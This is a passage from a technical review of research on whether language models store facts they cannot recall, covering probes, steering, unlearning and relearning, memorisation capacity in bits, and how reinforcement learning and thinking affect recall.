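K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model outputs. The researchers tried the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from the probe. If the internal score gives a clearly higher *K* than any external score, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

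One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The example has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Score for Gemma-2-9B | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
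| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked the six answers perfectly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct. Used as a yes-or-no classifier, it would have rejected all six.

The internal *K* was higher than the external *K* for every model and every kind of question. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, 0.84 versus 0.60), with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability of calling the answer correct, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing one.

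On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any of the samples. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Chance can't explain this, because the published counts imply roughly 220 different answers to each marriage question, so a random ranking would put the right one first less than 1% of the time.

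The researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, which turned recall into recognition. They found that hidden states can support recognition of facts that the model almost never recalls. This is of limited practical help. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the correct answer, but someone would have to supply that answer when the model didn't generate it.

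### Answers just below the top

Another method takes less compute because it needs no probe. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the right answer may rank high without ranking first. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the right answer appears among the *k* most probable tokens. For Llama-3-8B on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedic facts, it was the top token 17.2% of the time and among the top five 57.9% of the time. In some cases the model replied "unsure" while the right answer, or a piece of it, was the second most probable token.

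The matching rule is very loose. A token needs to share only three consecutive characters with the answer, so "ing" would count as a match for "Washington". With the top 100 tokens, Llama-3-8B reached 90.5% on DBpedia's most popular subjects. It also scored 69.7% on popular films, while the much larger Llama-3-70B scored 56.9%. The larger model is unlikely to have stored so much less about films, so some of the matches are probably accidental. An evaluator could estimate how many by checking the same tokens against the answers to other questions.

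A second experiment by Tao and colleagues provides better evidence. They stopped the models from writing "unsure", and correct answers on the popular DBpedia subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. Some of the new correct answers must be lucky guesses, but even if none were, the gains are a small fraction of what one would expect from the 90.5%.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

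A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them and rely little on what the model stores. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, the researchers gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could do well only by memorising which label went with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

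| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's result is more convincing because that probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, low selectivity means that the researcher can't tell whether the hidden states contain the information.

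*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too simple. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. By that measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

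The linear probe in *Inside-Out* had no opportunity to learn the test answers, so memorising is not the main worry with the paper. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions, none of which appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Halving the number of training questions made little difference.

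The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. In the training pairs, the right answer matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong one was generated with a sampling setting that makes unlikely words more common. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test also had the dataset's wording, so a probe that gave higher scores to tidy, well-formed names would have an advantage on them. An evaluator could test for this by including a decoy among the candidate answers that is correct for a different question of the same kind, such as the name of somebody else's spouse. The evaluator would then count how often the probe ranks the decoy first.

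*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives some reason for concern about probes. When models generated the answers, a baseline that used only ten surface features of each answer matched or beat probes on data unlike the training set. The paper also tested models on judging whether items were valid. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the items well. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a probe improved the ranking by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' replies were wrong mainly because they leaned towards one of the two words, which in signal detection theory is a problem with criterion rather than sensitivity.

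That second result is a weaker objection to *Inside-Out*. *Inside-Out* calculated the probability of calling an answer correct by comparing only two possible replies, so this probability ranks answers in the same order as the difference between the two replies' scores. The probe still did better. The surface features are a more serious challenge to the 40% gap.

Another recent paper, *Masked by Consensus* (2026), tests whether a probe that predicts which questions a model gets right is only detecting easy questions. It compares a probe trained on the model's own hidden states with one trained on a different model's. If Llama's hidden states predict Qwen's correct answers as well as Qwen's own do, the probe may be relying only on question difficulty. The comparison can miss a real difference when both models get mostly the same questions right, because each model's hidden states then predict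 the other's correct answers well. The paper therefore looks separately at questions on which the models disagree.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe on hidden states to find the right option and another to predict which option the model would choose. The first probe found the right option more often than the model did. The second predicted the model's choice with even higher accuracy, often above 90%. Hidden states therefore contain strong information about the answer the model will give, and a probe trained to find the right option may partly rely on that information.

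*LUMOS* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that studies of this kind rarely check what the model saw in training. Including half of a set of invented facts in the training data would help here too, because the probe's results on the other half would show how often it can succeed on plausibility alone.

### What a causal test would add

A successful probe shows that someone with access to the hidden states can extract the information, but not that the model can use it. To test whether the model can use it, a researcher has to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues didn't run such a test, but they cite two studies in which altering a model's internal states, known as steering, led it to answer correctly where it had failed before.

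A related technique, patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes states from a written-out chain of reasoning and trains probes to separate those that work when patched from those that fail. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes with the labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

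Steering can also supply the answer, just as a hint can. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a model has stored which band first played at the Boardwalk. A steering change computed from texts about Oasis might make the model write "Oasis" after any question about a club. The researcher should compute the change from other facts and check that it doesn't produce "Oasis" when the question names a different club. A random change of the same size is a useful second control. If the change computed from other facts brings out the right answer and the random one doesn't, the model had probably stored the fact and could use it once steering removed the obstacle.

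A failed causal test or probe is less informative than a successful one. Hidden states reflect one text at a time, so a fact stored in the weights may leave no readable trace in them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point to models trained to forget certain material. Probes on these models' hidden states did poorly, but carefully worded prompts could still bring the material out.

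### Relearning what seemed lost

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, found a way in the 1880s to detect memories that he could no longer recall. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed himself learning them again. If a list took 20 minutes the first time and 12 minutes the second, the savings were 8 minutes, or 40%. He must have retained something of the list, even if he could not recite any of it before relearning it.

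Researchers have tried the same with language models by counting the training steps needed to restore a lost fact. The count is hard to interpret because training on a fact teaches it, and a model that had never stored the fact might learn it just as quickly. Some developers also deliberately make their models slow to retrain, which would hide any savings.

Deeb and Roger avoid retraining on the facts they test. They study unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular information from a model. They randomly split a set of facts that a developer has tried to remove into *T* and *V*, retrain the model on *T*, and test it on *V*. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man appeared in 1980. If the model recovers the facts in *V*, the retraining can't have taught them, so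 the weights must still have contained them after unlearning.

The paper also gives an exact definition of removal. Let *θ* be the weights before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) the weights afterwards, and *Y* the answer to a question that nobody could guess. Unlearning has removed the information if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different.

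The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions, with 628 facts in *T* and 157 in *V*. One set covered the years of twentieth-century events. The researchers tried three kinds of unlearning, which made the facts less probable, disturbed the model's hidden states on the topic, or trained it on wrong answers. They measured success as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

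For facts from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Most of the information was evidently still in the weights.

The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, which gives a recovery rate of 88%. A model with nothing left to recover would still be expected to score 25% by blind guessing, which gives a rate of 31%. Correcting both models' scores for guessing gives 73% and 61%, and a recovery rate of 83%.

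For their other main result, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then tried to remove those years. After two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on *V* after retraining on *T*. If the original model scored close to 100%, the unlearned models did hardly better than the model that had never seen the birth years. The uncertainty on each score is about 5.5 points, so there is no clear sign that the birth years survived. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Invented facts are convenient for experiments, but those added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pre-training.

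An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for the birthdays, that retraining seemed to bring the information back. Some names in that version appeared twice with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

The researchers also tested whether the method can find information that a model is known to store. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. The first half did not change during this step, so it still contained all the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the other suppressed birthdays to 83%.

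Retraining can still miss stored facts. If a model suppresses each fact in a different place, restoring those in *T* may not restore those in *V*. Retraining would also have missed most of what the small models had stored when they memorised invented biographies in a fixed wording. So although recovering a fact is strong evidence that the model stored it, failing to recover it proves little. Recovery also doesn't show how the model will behave in ordinary use, since users don't retrain a model before asking it a question.

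### Counting bits

The methods so far look for particular facts, but researchers can also measure, in bits, how much information a model can store in total. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Naming one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, identifying the city takes only one more bit, so the model must supply the other 6.6.

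With ordinary text, this calculation mixes storage with inference. A model can complete a sum that it has never seen, for example. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, excluded inference by training small models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. No token gives any clue to the next, so a model that has not stored the sequence can do no better than a 1 in 2,048 guess each time. A token carries log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, and a sequence carries 64 × 11, or 704. For *N* sequences, the number of bits that the model has memorised is

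M = 704N − Σ(−log₂ p(x))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence *x*, and the sum covers all *N* of them. The second term is the number of bits still needed to write the sequences down with the model's help.

As the researchers added sequences, *M* rose and then levelled off at between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter for models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. This is a lower bound on how much the models can store, because the training algorithm may not find the best possible weights. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the models used little of the extra precision for storage.

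At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits. Each sequence takes 704 bits, so the model can store about 5,100 complete sequences. If the training set has 51,000 sequences and the total stays the same, the model holds an average of about 70 bits per sequence, a tenth of what it needs. If it spreads those bits evenly, the probability of writing a given sequence rises enormously, from 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ to about 2⁻⁶³⁴, but is still too unlikely to happen in practice.

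A model can therefore store a measurable amount of information about a text without being able to recall any of it. Using real text, Morris and colleagues identified which passages had been in the training data from only the probabilities the models assigned to them. They did this with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although the models could not reproduce any passage when given its beginning.

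Allen-Zhu and Li had reached a lower figure in 2024, using invented biographies. Other experiments on random material have produced both higher and lower figures than theirs. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small models memorised random links between numbers, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
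|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.6 |
| *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* | A random number for each pair of numbers | 2.9 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |

One reason for the gap between 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter is the training material. A model trained on biographies has to connect each fact with a name across many wordings and use some of its weights to process English sentences. It can then answer questions about the facts, while a model trained on random sequences can only continue the sequences. The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained on about two billion sequences in total, so a model with a set of 16,000 was trained on each one about 128,000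 times. Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at the figure of 2 by calculating the least information that a model would need to predict the facts as accurately as it did. Morris and colleagues mistakenly attribute that figure to quantization, which means storing weights in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used quantization in a separate test, where reducing each weight to 8 bits did not lower capacity and reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

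Neither explanation accounts for the 0.8 figure, which also comes from random data. The number of bits stored per parameter evidently depends on the task, the network and the training.

Real training text lowers the figure further for rare facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much worthless text, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, similar to the web address of a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. A model may therefore have enough room for a fact and still not store it, because the fact appeared too few times in training.

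A model's capacity sets a rough ceiling on how much text it can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have stored more than a tiny part of that text word for word. This assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which was measured on very small models, holds for one several hundred times larger.

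*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it, taking 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range. The range alone makes such an estimate uncertain by a factor of two. The method also relies on the model's answers, so a model that stores many facts but recalls few of them would appear smaller than it is. An evaluator can't determine from a total in bits whether the model stores a particular fact, such as where Oasis first played.

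## Do reinforcement learning and thinking add information or make it easier to reach?

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that thinks before it answers, on questions from TriviaQA. Each reply earned a reward of

r = a + 0.1(f − 1)

where *a* is 1 if the answer exactly matches a reference answer, 0.5 if it contains a reference answer along with other words, and 0 otherwise. The term *f* is 1 if the reply marks its answer with the required tags and 0 if it doesn't.

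"Kim Campbell" therefore earns 1 point as the name of Canada's first woman prime minister, while "Kim Campbell, who served in 1993" earns half a point. The model wrote eight replies to each question, and training made a reply more likely if its reward was above the average for the eight. If all eight replies name Kim Campbell but four add extra words, the average is 0.75. Training then makes the four short replies more likely, even though the model retrieved the answer every time.

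The researchers scored the trained model by exact match and by a looser measure. For the looser measure, GPT-5 mini extracts the single answer a reply commits to, and a program checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. This measure doesn't penalize extra words or reward listing several guesses.

| Test | Exact match, before | Exact match, after | Looser measure, before | Looser measure, after |
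|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points but the looser measure rose by only 9.9, so nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain is a format effect. If the looser measure catches every answer the model retrieved, *e* in the accounting formula rose from 0.61 to 0.91. On Natural Questions, asking the trained model to think step by step raised its score on the looser measure by 1.6 points but lowered its exact-match score by 3.1.

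### The other ten points

Better retrieval is only one explanation for the 9.9 points. Training may also have taught the model some of the answers, because a reward shows whether a guess was right. Learning a fact from nothing this way is slow, since a model choosing blindly among 200 cities would find the right one in eight tries only about 4% of the time. But rewards can also strengthen facts that the model already half knows, which would help on any test question about the same facts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, point out that Ma and Hewitt's experiment does not separate the effect of this exposure to facts from that of better retrieval.

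The model may also have learned to guess more, because the reward, like plain accuracy, gave a refusal no more credit than an error. When asked which country has the Manuel M. Torres Dam as its largest hydro plant, the trained model considered Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico. It also named the right river, so it was not guessing blindly, but its thinking doesn't show how much of the answer was guessed rather than recalled. Counting refusals before and after training would give a rough idea of how much guessing contributed.

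The results on the other tests make learned answers a less likely explanation, because those questions came from different sources. The looser score rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, while the 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA could be chance. However, these gains could also reflect a habit of guessing, which would carry over to new questions. Some of the benefit was not specific to recall, since accuracy on the MATH competition problems rose from 80.9% to 83.9%. That gain disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking.

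Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the original model on its own correct replies, without further rewards. This raised the looser TriviaQA score by 3.7 points and exact match by 2.3. The fine-tuning thus produced over a third of the recall gain but little of the format gain, presumably because the replies were in the old format.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't add to what they store, but it can raise a score. Before the extra training, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.1% on the looser TriviaQA measure with thinking and 45.2% when the researchers made it skip thinking. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking mostly recovered facts a model had already stored.

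In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used a series of controls to find out why. They chose models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the weights were the same in both conditions. Most of the controls used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sets of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified* and a set from EntityQuestions that covered the same four subjects as *Inside-Out*, such as who a person is married to. Few of these questions need any working out, and thinking did not clearly help more on those labelled as needing reasoning or several steps than on the rest.

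The researchers first replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original thinking. This text contains no information about the question, but the model still computes hidden states for every token and can use that extra computation when it answers.

| Before answering, the model had | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 20.6% | 45.7% |
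| Meaningless text of the same length | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own thinking | about 28% | about 57% |

The comparison is approximate because the last row comes from slightly smaller sets of 975 and 961 questions, but the meaningless text seems to have produced most of the gain in single-reply accuracy.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the model answers better in thinking mode simply because it had more training in that mode. With thinking switched on, a single "Let me think." did consistently worse than the repeated version, so the length itself helped. But on *SimpleQA Verified*, results improved up to a total input of 2,048 tokens and declined from 4,096 onwards.

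They then tested the content of the thinking. Another model listed the facts that Gemini had recalled while thinking, leaving out those that restated the question or gave its answer. Gemini then received these facts in its prompt, with thinking switched off. A control prompt of equal length only repeated that it contained no factual information. Gemini did much better with the facts than with the control prompt, and when it had many tries at each question, the facts gave most of the improvement that thinking had given.

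For one question, Gemini had to name the tenth king of Nepal. It named the wrong king with thinking switched off, but listed all ten while thinking. When given the first nine, it correctly named Birendra with thinking switched off. The list may have helped it recall the next king, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers.

The prompt could also reveal the answer more directly, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in another context. When the researchers removed every mention of it, the facts helped less, but still more than the control. If Gemini wrote some of the remaining facts after finding the answer, they might describe it without naming it. Using only facts written before the answer first appeared would prevent this.

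### False facts along the way

Facts that a model recalls while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini check each recalled fact with a web search, then compared replies in which all the recalled facts were correct with replies in which at least one was wrong.

| Facts recalled while thinking | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
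| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so replies with false facts would be right less often even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared replies with and without false facts to the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them and found slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would be expected if the false facts made no difference. But some questions had as few as ten replies of one kind, and random error in the rates on the horizontal axis also flattens the slope. The average difference in success rate within questions would be a better measure.

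A false fact may also be a symptom of poor recall in that reply rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise sound thinking would test whether they do harm. Either way, a false fact is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. Keeping only replies whose recalled facts are correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, but someone would have to check the facts first.

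### One success in many tries

The main measure in *Thinking to Recall* was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is right. If each reply is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers estimate it by collecting *n* replies, of which *c* are right, and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* that include a right one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

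where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. With one right reply in 100, pass@1 is 1%, pass@10 is 10% and pass@100 is 100%.

Pass@k can reveal answers that a model rarely gives, but it also counts lucky guesses. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent guesses will include at least one right answer 63% of the time. Thinking could raise pass@k just by making the guesses more varied. A model that gives the same wrong name 100 times scores zero, but it may well find the right one if it tries 50 different names.

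Thinking raised pass@k for all three models the researchers tested, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The researchers limited lucky guesses on EntityQuestions by choosing subjects with many possible answers. Thinking also raised accuracy on a single reply, which more varied guessing would not explain. Testing the models on facts too recent for them to have stored would show how often lucky guesses still succeed.

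### Does reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, a program can check the final answer and assign the reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether this training gives models new abilities or makes solutions they could already produce more likely.

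A hypothetical example shows the difference between adding information and making it easier to reach. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 40% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Tries per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
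| 100 | almost 100% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one try but lowered it with 256 tries.

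Luck is a possible explanation here too, because a wrong method can produce the right number. The researchers read the solutions to school mathematics problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where it is hard to pass a set of tests by luck.

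They compared this with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. Distillation raised the success rate at every number of tries, as expected of training that adds new information. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning mainly changes a model's outputs. It found that the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors did not account for the improvement.

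Several replies argue that reinforcement learning can do more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) claims that this training builds new abilities by improving simple steps that a model then combines. For example, a model that gets each of three steps right 10% of the time solves the whole problem 0.1% of the time. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 73% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, so whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

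*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving others that it had solved before. Part of the improvement could be luck. A problem that the model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 tries and a 40% chance of being solved in the next. Giving the original model a second set of tries would show how many problems change from unsolved to solved without training. However, training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the original model's, which is harder to explain by luck.

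Researchers disagree partly because they chose different problems. Training has nothing to reinforce if every reply to a problem is wrong. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems just at the edge of its ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model rarely solves are also the ones it is most likely to become unable to solve after training.

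### Rewarding answers at random

If training mainly strengthens what a model can already do, it might work even when the rewards are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

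Shao and colleagues suspected a side effect of the training algorithm, which limits how far an update can push a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, training stops pushing a 10% token upwards once it reaches 12%, but a 90% token can rise to 100%. Random rewards could therefore slowly favour whatever the model already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this effect is too small to explain the gains, and that stronger models gain because fewer of their wrong answers earn a reward by accident.

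*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out. If so, part of the gain on MATH-500 came from better recall of stored answers.

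Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and gave each one 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They also proved that if each reward is drawn independently of the question, the reply and everything before it, then

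I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where *R* is the reward, *C* is whether the reply is right, *H* is the training history and *X* is the question. The reward therefore carries no information about which replies are right.

| Saved version | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pre-training | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

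At the end of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from scratch in 500 steps of training with correct rewards, so the rewards probably made existing abilities usable. Slightly later, after more specialised training, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The gain didn't last. Across 12 versions of the model from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. The averages are the figures to rely on, because picking out the best run requires the right answers.

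In a further control, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and end with a number in a set format, one run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model had no real problems on which to practise arithmetic, but it could have become more consistent at writing out its steps and giving an answer in the required format. The researchers acknowledge that the improvement may be superficial. Publishing the share of readable replies before and after training, as Mehta recommends for format tests, would help to settle whether it is.

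### Facts that the training did not cover

A model can assemble a new proof from steps it already knows, but it can't work out where Oasis first played, which makes it easier to test whether training adds facts. If an evaluator trains a model on some facts and tests it on unrelated ones, as Deeb and Roger did, any improvement has to come from better guessing, better expression, or information the model had already stored.

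Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. They told the models to answer without reasoning and used a language model to judge the answers. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Model | Before | Trained with the judge's rewards | Trained with exact-match rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.15 | 46.39 | 32.12 |
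| OLMo-2-7B | 22.79 | 36.91 | 24.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.42 | 34.12 | 25.12 |

Exact-match rewards produced much smaller gains. They give no credit for a correct answer worded differently, so training has fewer successes to reinforce. Strict scoring can therefore slow the training that would make stored facts easier to retrieve.

After training with the judge, the models did as well with one or two tries as they had with 16 or 32 before it. With 256 tries, most of the difference between the models before and after training disappeared. The researchers conclude that training made stored answers more likely and did not add new ones. The narrowing gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a guess with a 1% chance of being right on each try would be right at least once in 256 tries 92% of the time.

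Another of their results avoids this problem by looking at single answers after training. Among questions a model had first answered wrongly, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 earlier samples, and 6% to 13% of those with none. A fact that never appears in 128 samples may therefore still be stored.

Some corrections may instead come from the model learning what kind of answer the test accepts. People's search queries can be vague about how precise an answer should be, and a model can learn the usual level of detail from rewards. This might help explain why scores rose by 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions and 6 to 11 on TriviaQA but hardly changed on SimpleQA. However, SimpleQA is also so hard for these models that training on it produces few right answers to reinforce. Training on one set of questions also improved results on the others, apart from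 SimpleQA, so the conventions of a single test can't explain all the gains.

Without training any models, Zhang and colleagues found evidence of stored but unused facts by asking models what medical codes mean. To identify code 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter, a model can first recall the chapter on urinary procedures, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the code itself. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right description 54.1% of the time when answering directly, 63.2% when asked to explain its answer, and 71.7% when told to work through the hierarchy. The hierarchy prompt described how to search but contained none of the facts. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason, scored 77.8% without being told how to search, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

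The researchers also ran a stricter training experiment with Qwen3-8B. They counted how often each question's subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a public collection of training text they used as a stand-in for Qwen's own. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared close together, then tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appeared close together more than 100 times. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, and the model had failed every question in three earlier runs.

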